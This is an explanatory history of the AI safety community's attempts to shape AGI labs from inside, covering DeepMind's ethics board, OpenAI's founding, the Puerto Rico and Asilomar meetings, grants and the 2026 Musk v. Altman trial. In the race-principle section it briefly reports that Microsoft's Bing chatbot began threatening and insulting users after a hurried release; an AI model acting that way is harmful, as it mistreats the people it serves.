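# Influencing AGI labs from inside through funding, board seats and safety staff, 2014–2023

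## What the inside strategy was and who pursued it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In 2014 nobody had built one, and only a handful of organisations, the AGI labs, said openly that they were trying to. A small group of researchers, donors and writers thought that one of the labs would eventually succeed, and that this might end in catastrophe because the system might pursue goals its developers never intended or its owners might misuse it. Over the following decade many in this group, the AI safety community, tried to lower the risk by gaining influence within the labs. They attached conditions to the sale of a company, bought shares, gave grants, sat on boards, helped design a legal structure meant to put safety above profit, and took research jobs. Together these efforts can be called the inside strategy, as opposed to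 regulating the labs, opposing them or working somewhere else.

### The labs and the people around them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building AGI. Google bought it in January 2014, which gave it computing power and salaries that no independent group could match. Two years later its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go.

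OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit in San Francisco, partly in answer to DeepMind. Elon Musk, its largest early donor, told a court in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google's profit-driven lab, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Sam Altman, later its chief executive, testified in the same case that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, Gold and Delouya reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. The other founders included Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, whose recruitment from Google took what he called "a big team effort", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). By August 2017 OpenAI had a bot that could beat a leading professional at the video game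 Dota 2.

Open Philanthropy (2017), in a document published that March, identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the only two organisations in industry that were explicitly working toward transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Transformative AI was its term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A third organisation, the start-up Vicarious, might have qualified but published too little for the foundation to be confident. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Former OpenAI staff did not found Anthropic until 2021.

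The people who feared catastrophe contributed in different ways. Moskovitz, Tuna and Musk had money, as did Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype and invested early in DeepMind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had supplied much of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, used his contacts among academics and lab leaders to convene meetings. Legg at DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano at OpenAI, had the technical skill to work on the problem inside their labs. Many of the funders and younger staff came through effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

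The people involved were few enough that their roles overlapped. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, and both lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this. These ties made access to a lab easy, but they also complicate the foundation's judgement of which labs mattered, because it relied heavily on its technical advisers for that judgement and two of them were employed by a lab it picked.

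### The theory as a chain of steps

Open Philanthropy gave an unusually plain account of the reasoning behind the inside strategy when it explained why it was giving OpenAI $30 million and taking a board seat. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and relatively little from the money. It argued that leading labs would be where people could do safety research effectively, would give that research standing in the wider field, and would help shape policy if transformative AI seemed near. If that happened within twenty years, the foundation thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on risk.

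The inside strategy starts with access to a lab, through money, a job or friendship with the founders. That access is useful only if the lab becomes one of the few that matter, so the strategy involved predicting which labs those would be, perhaps decades ahead. It is weaker when many labs compete, because influence at one lab then affects less of the total risk, and a lab that holds back may just be overtaken by one that does not.

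Access is then supposed to bring trust and information. A director or adviser who is regularly in the building hears about plans while they can still be changed, and the lab's leaders come to treat a warning as coming from a colleague rather than an opponent. This works if the leaders share the concern, or at least report honestly to people who do. But leaders who share a fear of AGI may still favor a different remedy. Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" in 2017, though it had disagreed with them at the launch about whether spreading AI widely would make it safer, and it expected there might be further disagreements. Honest reporting matters just as much. Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, testified in 2026 that the lab's structure could work only if its leadership kept the board informed, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial.

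Insiders who gain trust and information also gain a say in what a lab studies, what it publishes, when it releases a system and whose investment it accepts. That say may be limited to persuasion, which a chief executive can ignore, or it may include a vote. OpenAI's directors, for instance, had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive.

Finally, insiders' influence has to change what the lab does at a critical moment, for example by leading it to hold back a dangerous system while a rival presses on. Somebody must recognise that moment, which is hard if danger builds up through many small releases. Formal power also has to withstand pressure from investors with billions at stake and employees whose wealth depends on the company. McCauley said she was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined because she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

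The strategy depended mostly on three assumptions: that few labs would matter, that their leaders shared the concern, and that formal power would hold under pressure. Modest doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance of working, assuming the earlier ones had, would give the whole strategy about a 24 per cent chance. It could still make sense at those odds. Open Philanthropy described itself as willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact, and if the danger is a catastrophe for everyone, a one-in-four chance of averting it would be well worth the money.

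The foundation also expected benefits even if the last step never happened: a better understanding of AI research, relationships with leading scientists, and respectable careers for people who wanted to work on safety. So a grant, board seat or hire could help the field grow without changing any large decision. Both kinds of effect should be judged against what would have happened without the grant, seat or hire. The gains also have to be weighed against the fact that most of OpenAI's work in 2017 went into making AI more capable, and a donor who gave it general support was paying for that too.

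The main alternatives at the time were independent research, public campaigning and regulation. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford tried to solve the technical and strategic problems before any lab needed the answers. Campaigners could have turned public worry into pressure on the labs, but many in the field feared being ridiculed or antagonising the scientists whose cooperation they wanted. In July 2017, Musk urged American state governors to regulate AI, but few politicians had given AGI any thought at the time.

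The chief episodes of the following decade, with the lever at work in each, were these.

| Date | Episode | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics and safety board | Sale condition |
| January 2015 | Lab leaders and safety researchers meet in Puerto Rico | Personal contact |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit | Donations, legal structure |
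| January 2017 | A larger meeting at Asilomar, California, agrees on a set of AI principles | Personal contact |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces its grant to OpenAI | Grant, board seat |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board after a dispute over control | Donations, board seat |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns, under its nonprofit board | Legal structure |
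| 2021 | DeepMind's attempt to gain more independence from Google fails | Legal structure |
| 2021 | Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic | Jobs, a new lab |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes Altman, who returns within days | Board power |

### How anyone knows what happened

Most of these dealings took place in private, and many of the people present had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI had departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, which twelve former employees raised in a court brief in April 2025. Such agreements skew the public record because they bind the insiders who left unhappy.

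Documents from the time are useful because their writers did not yet know the outcome. Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation, for example, records what the foundation hoped for. But OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication, and a funder beginning a partnership is unlikely to list its partner's faults.

Memoirs and long interviews have the opposite weakness, since people tell the story knowing how it ended. The fullest recent account of DeepMind is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Mallaby also drew on people with little reason to flatter Hassabis, including Suleyman, who was by then estranged from him, and Sutskever, a rival. That makes the book better than an authorised biography, but Hassabis is still its main source for what he wanted or believed in private negotiations.

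The record is also likely to be fuller on failures of influence than on successes, a bias that no witness can correct. Quarrels produce lawsuits, leaks and resignations, while an adviser who talks a lab out of a bad idea in private may leave no trace. The lack of evidence for quiet successes is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

### The trial of 2026

The largest body of sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued in California state court in February 2024 and in the federal court for the Northern District of California that August. The defendants at trial were Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the lab between 2019 and 2023. Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded to commercial ends, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided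 the breach. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit.

Part of the dispute bears on whether a donor can steer a lab. Musk's lawyers argued that he had donated his $38 million for a specific nonprofit mission. They cited a 2015 text message in which he answered Altman's request for money with "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." The defence replied that the gifts had no conditions and created no trust for Musk to enforce. It added that Musk had favoured a for-profit arm so long as he controlled it, and that he was now suing a competitor of xAI, his own company.

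The trial began in Oakland on 27 April and lasted three weeks. Jurors heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. They also heard from the former directors Helen Toner, McCauley and Shivon Zilis, and from Bret Taylor, who chairs the present board. Almost none of them were disinterested. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman valued his OpenAI stake at about $30 billion. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned, and Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, charged $1,500 an hour to testify for Musk about how nonprofit boards should behave. Piedmont Exedra noted that he assumed the facts Musk's lawyer gave him were true, so his opinions are not evidence for those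 facts.

Sworn testimony is still better than most of the available evidence, because opposing lawyers could test it and compare it with emails from the time. Press summaries of it need more care. Reports of the same day of Sutskever's testimony differ. Gold and Delouya wrote that he spent "months" gathering evidence against Altman, RTÉ reported "about a year", and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he thought about his concerns for about a year before acting. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, left a larger gap. Law360 reported that she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety and would not let counsel answer jurors' questions on it. She said the case was about a charitable trust. The transcripts therefore contain much more about who controlled OpenAI and what its board knew than about whether anybody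 made its systems safer.

On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. According to FindLaw, the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-offs were August 2021 and August 2022. He said he had understood what was happening only in 2022, as Microsoft's $10 billion investment approached, but the jury evidently thought he had known enough well before then.

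No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders abandoned its founding mission, so it is misleading to describe the verdict as clearing OpenAI, as some reports did. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a commentary on the court filings, explains that under the verdict form, jurors who found that a claim was filed too late did not have to decide whether anyone had breached a trust or been unjustly enriched. The jurors left those questions blank.

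The jury was also only advisory. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor who said that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The judge's own decision is the one that counts in law. She dismissed the claims from the bench and adopted the verdict in a written order on 20 May. Musk promised to appeal. According to Mondaq, by mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had not entered the separate final judgment he had requested so that he could appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit appeal in the headline of International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is from a different case, xAI's trade secrets suit. Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him, were still before the Oakland court, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole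 dispute.

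## Meetings with lab leaders, from Puerto Rico in 2015 to Asilomar in 2017

Inviting lab leaders to a meeting was the cheapest way to gain influence over the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer group that Tegmark, Tallinn and others started in 2014, held the two best-known meetings. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute expected a follow-up to the first to cost at least $150,000. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI two hundred times as much. But hosting a meeting doesn't bring votes or shares in a lab, so it can change what the lab does only by changing what its leaders believe or whom they trust.

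Tegmark thought the existing conversation was "completely dysfunctional", he recalled in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention. Outsiders such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned of catastrophe. Many AI researchers either ignored them or feared that the warnings would hurt their funding. The two groups rarely met, and each thought the other crazy or reckless. Bostrom worried that companies would band together and deny the risks, leaving safety researchers with ideas that nobody building AI would use. A friendly meeting could make the subject respectable and let future rivals get to know each other. It might also produce shared commitments while they still required little sacrifice, since no lab in 2015 had an AGI product to delay.

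### Puerto Rico, January 2015

About eighty people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. DeepMind's three founders sat on the scientific organising committee, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The committee also included Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Their involvement gave the meeting credibility with researchers who might have ignored an invitation from Bostrom. The founders' seats also gave DeepMind, the leading AGI lab, a say in how a conference on the dangers of its work would run.

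Musk, Sutskever, who was then at Google, and the leaders of Vicarious attended. The safety researchers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano, and Howie Lempel came from Open Philanthropy. Altman and Dario Amodei did not attend.

The organisers kept the press out and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission. They wanted candour, and a company researcher is less likely to admit a fear about the company's work if it could end up in a headline. But this also left the public with no record of what lab leaders said or promised. When The Last Invention's interviewer asked Tegmark whether the people in Puerto Rico had committed to avoiding a race, he answered "For sure", but the document he then read out was from Asilomar, two years later.

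The programme moved gradually to the contentious questions. Saturday covered economics. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, and were told to leave its consequences for the afternoon. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn then spoke about an intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly leave humans far behind. Legg and Yudkowsky joined the panel, and getting those two to sit together was itself an achievement. On both days the schedule left more than two hours after lunch for the beach and small groups. Tegmark, who was not a neutral witness to his own event, recalled that people who had thought each other crazy changed their minds over lunch and wine.

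The institute published an open letter shortly afterwards. Tegmark wanted to shift the conversation "from worrying to working", a line from his book *Life 3.0* that the study guide SuperSummary quotes. The signatories called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and an attached agenda listed possible topics, including jobs, legal liability and weapons. The technical topics included how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is what people want, how to protect the system from attack and how to keep it under human control once it is running. The agenda also covered superintelligence, but a researcher who thought AGI was centuries away could still sign because the same technical questions arise for self-driving cars.

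DeepMind's founders signed the open letter, as did research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Their signatures were valuable to anyone trying to get a safety paper past a sceptical department. But they are weak evidence that the signatories feared catastrophe, and none of them had agreed to build anything more slowly.

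### How Musk's $10 million became 37 grants

At the end of the conference, Musk promised $10 million for safety research, and the gift became public on 15 January. He explained the gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The institute set aside $6 million for a first round and invited proposals from anywhere in the world. Open Philanthropy described this as the first funding competition aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

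*AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought good projects would otherwise go unfunded, and on 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

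Bostrom received the largest sum, $1.5 million for a policy research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Several technical projects concerned how a machine could learn what people want. Owain Evans, for example, proposed to allow for procrastination and bad planning in algorithms that infer people's preferences from their choices. An algorithm that assumes people always choose well might conclude that someone who put off a tax return did not want it done. Christiano proposed systems that would act as their human operator would have acted if consulted, and Tom Dietterich wanted systems that would notice unfamiliar situations and turn to a human for help. Other grants funded work on AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of automation and human control of weapons.

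The best evidence on the results is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures measure activity, some of which would have happened anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to win a grant. It considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It identified nine more that it might have funded itself and that probably would not have happened without this money. Eight other grants went to people in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway.

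So perhaps a third of the projects were clear gains in the judgement of the foundation, which admitted it had not studied them in depth. The foundation also had close ties to the process. Its adviser, Amodei, sat on the review panel, and Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition, later joined the foundation's staff. Still, $7 million over three years is a small sum for a dozen worthwhile projects in a field that barely existed.

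The labs were using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but Open Philanthropy noted that it was somewhat under-represented in the programme. It also noted that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. Many projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

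The open letter may have helped the field as much as the grants did. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of it, and Russell pressed for similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Tegmark credits the Puerto Rico meeting with making safety papers normal at AI conferences. That is plausible, but AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the rapid progress of deep learning also made the subject harder to dismiss. Nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

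### Asilomar, January 2017

The institute held its second meeting from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on safety guidelines for gene-splicing in 1975. More than a hundred people came. The organisers wanted to find out whether the field could agree on how to develop AI. OpenAI had been founded since the first meeting, and DeepMind's leaders held fundraising talks at Asilomar connected with their bid for independence from Google.

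The organisers compiled a long list of opinions from published reports on AI's opportunities and threats, then distilled it into a set of draft principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

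That threshold shows that the principles had wide support, but it also favours vague wording. With roughly a hundred people present, about a dozen could block a proposal, and that many were likely to object to a rule that burdened the labs.

The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under this principle, a lab could work as fast as it liked if it kept to the standards. In 2017, however, there were no agreed safety standards for advanced AI. The principle also does not specify who would judge a breach. Its most demanding requirement is to "actively cooperate", which a lab cannot meet by being careful on its own. The principle that mentions an "arms race" deals only with autonomous weapons.

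Under the nineteenth principle, on capability caution, researchers should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Read literally, this is a modest statement about uncertainty. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked the implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case and lose little if they are wrong. His comparison works for spending on safety research, but less well for a lab deciding whether to delay a product, because preparing for the worst may then mean losing customers to a competitor. The principle also gave AGI enthusiasts a statement from their own field that nobody should rule their project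 out, which they had lacked before.

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk signed, as did Stephen Hawking. The online list eventually reached 5,720 names, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia article. They signed as individuals, so no company was bound, and the principles included no inspections, reports or penalties. After the 1975 meeting, the biologists' guidelines became a condition of American government research grants, but labs that paid for their own research had no such funder to answer to. Signers of the Asilomar principles risked only their reputations, and only if someone could show that they had broken a vaguely worded principle.

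### Friendships, hires and restraint

The meetings put people in touch. Viktoriya Krakovna, who helped organise Puerto Rico, later joined DeepMind's safety team, and Christiano went to OpenAI. When the ethics and safety board that Google had promised DeepMind met at Musk's company SpaceX in August 2015, several of the people involved already knew each other from San Juan. How much the meetings added is unclear, since Krakovna and Christiano already cared about AI risk and might well have joined the labs anyway. Friendly relations did not keep the labs together either, as Musk and Sutskever both helped found OpenAI within a year of spending a weekend with DeepMind's founders.

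There is much less evidence that the meetings restrained the labs. The results Tegmark cited to The Last Invention were Musk's money, safety papers and the principles. He did not cite any system that a lab had delayed or withheld because of the meetings, though he had every reason to.

Some people in the AI safety community suspect that the meetings, and the wider effort to popularise AI risk, did harm by spreading excitement about AGI. A rich or ambitious person who hears that AGI may come soon and determine humanity's future might conclude that someone trustworthy should build it first. Some of the organisers' language fits this worry. When the institute announced its grants, Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is "to maximize acceleration" and steering becomes a concern once the rocket picks up speed.

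Yudkowsky, who had spoken in Puerto Rico, later accused OpenAI's founders of destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Replies were divided in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that two leading labs are much harder to coordinate than one, but conceded that more labs would probably have appeared anyway. Another doubted that cooperation would have lasted even without OpenAI.

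The organisers argue that the alternative was worse. Tegmark said the taboo on safety faded once researchers saw that safety meant "concrete hands-on work" and not just people shouting at them to stop. Bostrom argued that the people building AI have to put safety measures into practice, so somebody had to talk to them. This defence is convincing for DeepMind, whose founders were already set on building AGI. It is less convincing for donors and newcomers. But Musk was alarmed about AI before Puerto Rico, and he and Altman had other reasons to start a lab, above all their fear of Google. The meeting may have strengthened Musk's resolve or introduced him to useful people, but nothing in the public record shows that it gave him the idea of starting one.

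### The race principle in 2023

Six years after Asilomar, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the race principle, were leading labs that openly competed with one another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Google announced its rival, Bard, and Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and soon began threatening and insulting users. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, the same day Anthropic released its chatbot Claude.

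Whether they broke it depends on how one reads it. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before announcing it, so the company could argue that it had cut no corners. The Bing release is harder to defend, because a few weeks of wider testing would probably have exposed the chatbot's behaviour. The labs fell furthest short on active cooperation, since they had no shared test that a model must pass before release and no agreement to wait for one another. Tegmark told The Last Invention that it was "very depressing" to see how the principles had aged, and blamed competitive pressure.

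By then his institute had changed its approach. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company two weeks earlier, signed it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, and no leading lab announced a pause. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. The forum was the closest they had come to the cooperation described at Asilomar, but it did not limit what its members could train or release.

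## DeepMind's ethics board and its failed bid for independence from Google

Google needed the consent of DeepMind's founders to buy the company, and before giving it they asked Google to accept outside oversight of any AGI they might build. Google promised this, but once the sale closed in January 2014, it owned DeepMind outright. The founders spent most of the next seven years trying to turn that promise into control that Google could not take back.

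### What DeepMind asked for and why Google agreed

By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that the founders insisted on two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. The military condition mattered in practice. Lin and Selinger (2014) pointed out in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* that Google bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military.

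The founders' bargaining power depended on whether they had to sell, and accounts differ on that. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but changed his mind when the big companies began paying huge sums for researchers. In late 2012 DeepMind had bid in an auction for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students, but it soon dropped out and Google hired the three for $44 million. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, writes that Hassabis had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. DeepMind could probably have survived alone for some time, but it might have lost its best people. Hassabis could therefore refuse any single buyer as long as another was waiting.

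Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders more money but would not accept their conditions. Tallinn, an early investor, told the Guardian that Google's promise of a neutral board was part of the reason DeepMind chose the lower offer, although he had not seen the details of the negotiations. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's history, Hassabis also turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If Hassabis already preferred to do his research at Google, the founders gave up less for oversight than the difference between the offers suggests.

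Google accepted the conditions. They barely restricted Google in 2014, when DeepMind had no AGI and no product that an army wanted, and refusing them could have sent the whole team to Facebook. But Google was paying more than $500 million, and the conditions would give outsiders a say over what might become the most valuable thing it owned. It would therefore have much more reason to object once the technology was worth something.

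Hodson reported that the two sides put the promise into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior barristers in London drew up. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board control of the core AGI technology, whenever it was created. Hodson's source, a person familiar with the deal, thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

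Neither side has published the agreement, and Hodson does not give the details that would determine its force. The board's control would begin only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, and an owner that wanted to keep control could keep denying that its systems qualified. Somebody would also have to be able to sue. DeepMind was poorly placed to do so, because the sole shareholder of a British company can normally replace its directors, and the new directors could drop the case. The agreement would be much stronger if the founders or outside board members could enforce it in their own names. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the board, which would make it at best partly independent of the lab it was supposed to oversee.

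### The only known meeting, August 2015

The board met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. *Ego, Fear and Money* (ABS News Service, 2023), a longer version of the Metz article, lists some of those present. They included Musk, DeepMind's founders, Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied risks to humanity's survival. Ord was the only person listed who fitted the founders' original description of an independent ethicist.

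The founders reported that they were pressing ahead and knew their work carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and feared that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. He thought Google would have to share its wealth by helping provide a basic income for people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page argued that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

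The meeting ended without a conclusion, and it is hard to see what the board could have decided. DeepMind had no AGI, so the board had nothing to take control of and no release to approve or block. Suleyman's proposal concerned Google's money, over which the board had no authority. The men who did have that authority were at the meeting and disagreed with him. The board never met again, according to ABS News Service.

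Mallaby also claims that Musk used what he learned at the meeting to start a rival. OpenAI opened four months later, with Musk and Hoffman among its backers. Musk gave a different reason under oath, according to Fortune (2026): "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk dated that conversation to 2015, but Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, dates the insult to 2013. Isaacson adds that Musk left the safety council's only meeting thinking the council was worthless, and began hosting dinners about how to counter Google.

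Isaacson implies that the council met before May 2015, but Metz and colleagues give an exact date in August and cite three people who knew about the meeting. If they are right, the meeting could not have given Musk the idea for a new AI lab, because he was already planning one. Emails from the 2026 trial show that Altman sent him an outline in June 2015, and Musk answered "Agree on all". Musk may well have learned at the meeting how far DeepMind had got, and that Page would not restrain it. Mallaby's version probably reflects in part the view of Hassabis, who had good reason to feel betrayed.

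Even the weaker version of the charge points to a problem with outside oversight. Overseers have to see a lab's plans, and the people Google's leaders would listen to in 2015 were mostly rich technologists who could start or fund a competitor. Nothing in the public record suggests that the board's members promised not to do so. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board for OpenAI, with himself and Musk as its first two members, that would hold a "second key" for releases. This would have avoided leaks to rivals, but the board would not have been independent of the lab.

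### Years without names

The public learned of DeepMind's ethics board from a leak. On the day the sale became known, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up the board, citing two people familiar with the deal. Within two weeks, Lin and Selinger asked what DeepMind was so worried about. Hassabis later confirmed that an ethics committee had been a condition of the sale, according to Android Authority, but neither company would name the members.

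The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published in January 2017, describes three years of asking about the board, in which the paper got one answer on the record. In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". Its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. That spring he told another interviewer that the board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that their names would probably come out "shortly" (quoted in pbokelly, 2016, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*). The names did not come out, and Hodson could not get them in 2019 either.

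These statements are hard to reconcile with a board that met only once. Hassabis may have been presenting a failure favorably, or he may have been describing a second board that DeepMind was trying to recruit, since philosophers and lawyers do not sound much like the group at SpaceX. A spokesperson told the Guardian in 2017 that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that bringing them up to date took a lot of time, which fits the second explanation a little better. Neither explanation is evidence that a board was reviewing DeepMind's work in those years.

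Bostrom defended the silence, telling the Guardian that because the board dealt with long-term issues, it mattered more for DeepMind to do it well than quickly. He added that he could think of no other small company that had tried to bind its buyer in this way. Secrecy also lets members hear confidential plans. But it takes away the main sanction available to an overseer without a vote, resigning and explaining why, because a resignation means little to a public that never knew of the appointment.

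The founders seem to have doubted the arrangement. Late in 2016 an interviewer asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without any oversight. He said he had asked Page exactly that question, according to Nature World News (2016).

### Project Mario

The founders next sought to change who governed DeepMind. Four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, with its less conventional businesses as separate companies alongside Google. This gave the founders an opening, because DeepMind could in principle become one of those companies or something more independent. The talks that followed were known inside DeepMind as Project Mario, and Mallaby gives the most detailed account of them.

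At the start Google had all the legal powers of an owner, including the power to appoint and dismiss DeepMind's directors, set its budget and sell it. The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If everybody voted, a majority needed five, so either side would have had to persuade at least two of the independents. The independents would have had a much stronger position than members of an ethics panel, because directors can approve budgets and hire or fire the chief executive without waiting for someone to declare that AGI has arrived.

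Control of the board would still have depended largely on who chose the three independent directors and who could remove them. If Alphabet chose all three, it could expect to win most votes. If both sides had to agree on each director, either could keep a seat empty. As long as Alphabet owned the shares, it could also replace the whole board unless it had signed away that right. The split of seats would therefore have protected DeepMind only if the company's constitution prevented Alphabet from changing it.

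The talks produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract, and either side can usually still walk away. Alphabet had therefore agreed in principle to DeepMind's independence but still controlled the company.

DeepMind's bargaining strength was probably near its height. More than 200 million people had watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that March, and Google would have looked foolish if the team behind it had left. Hodson thought Hassabis's real power over Google came from such publicity and from the loyalty of his researchers, whom Google would rather employ indirectly than lose to Facebook or Apple. But if the researchers left, they could take only their knowledge, and Google would keep the code, the computers and the company's name.

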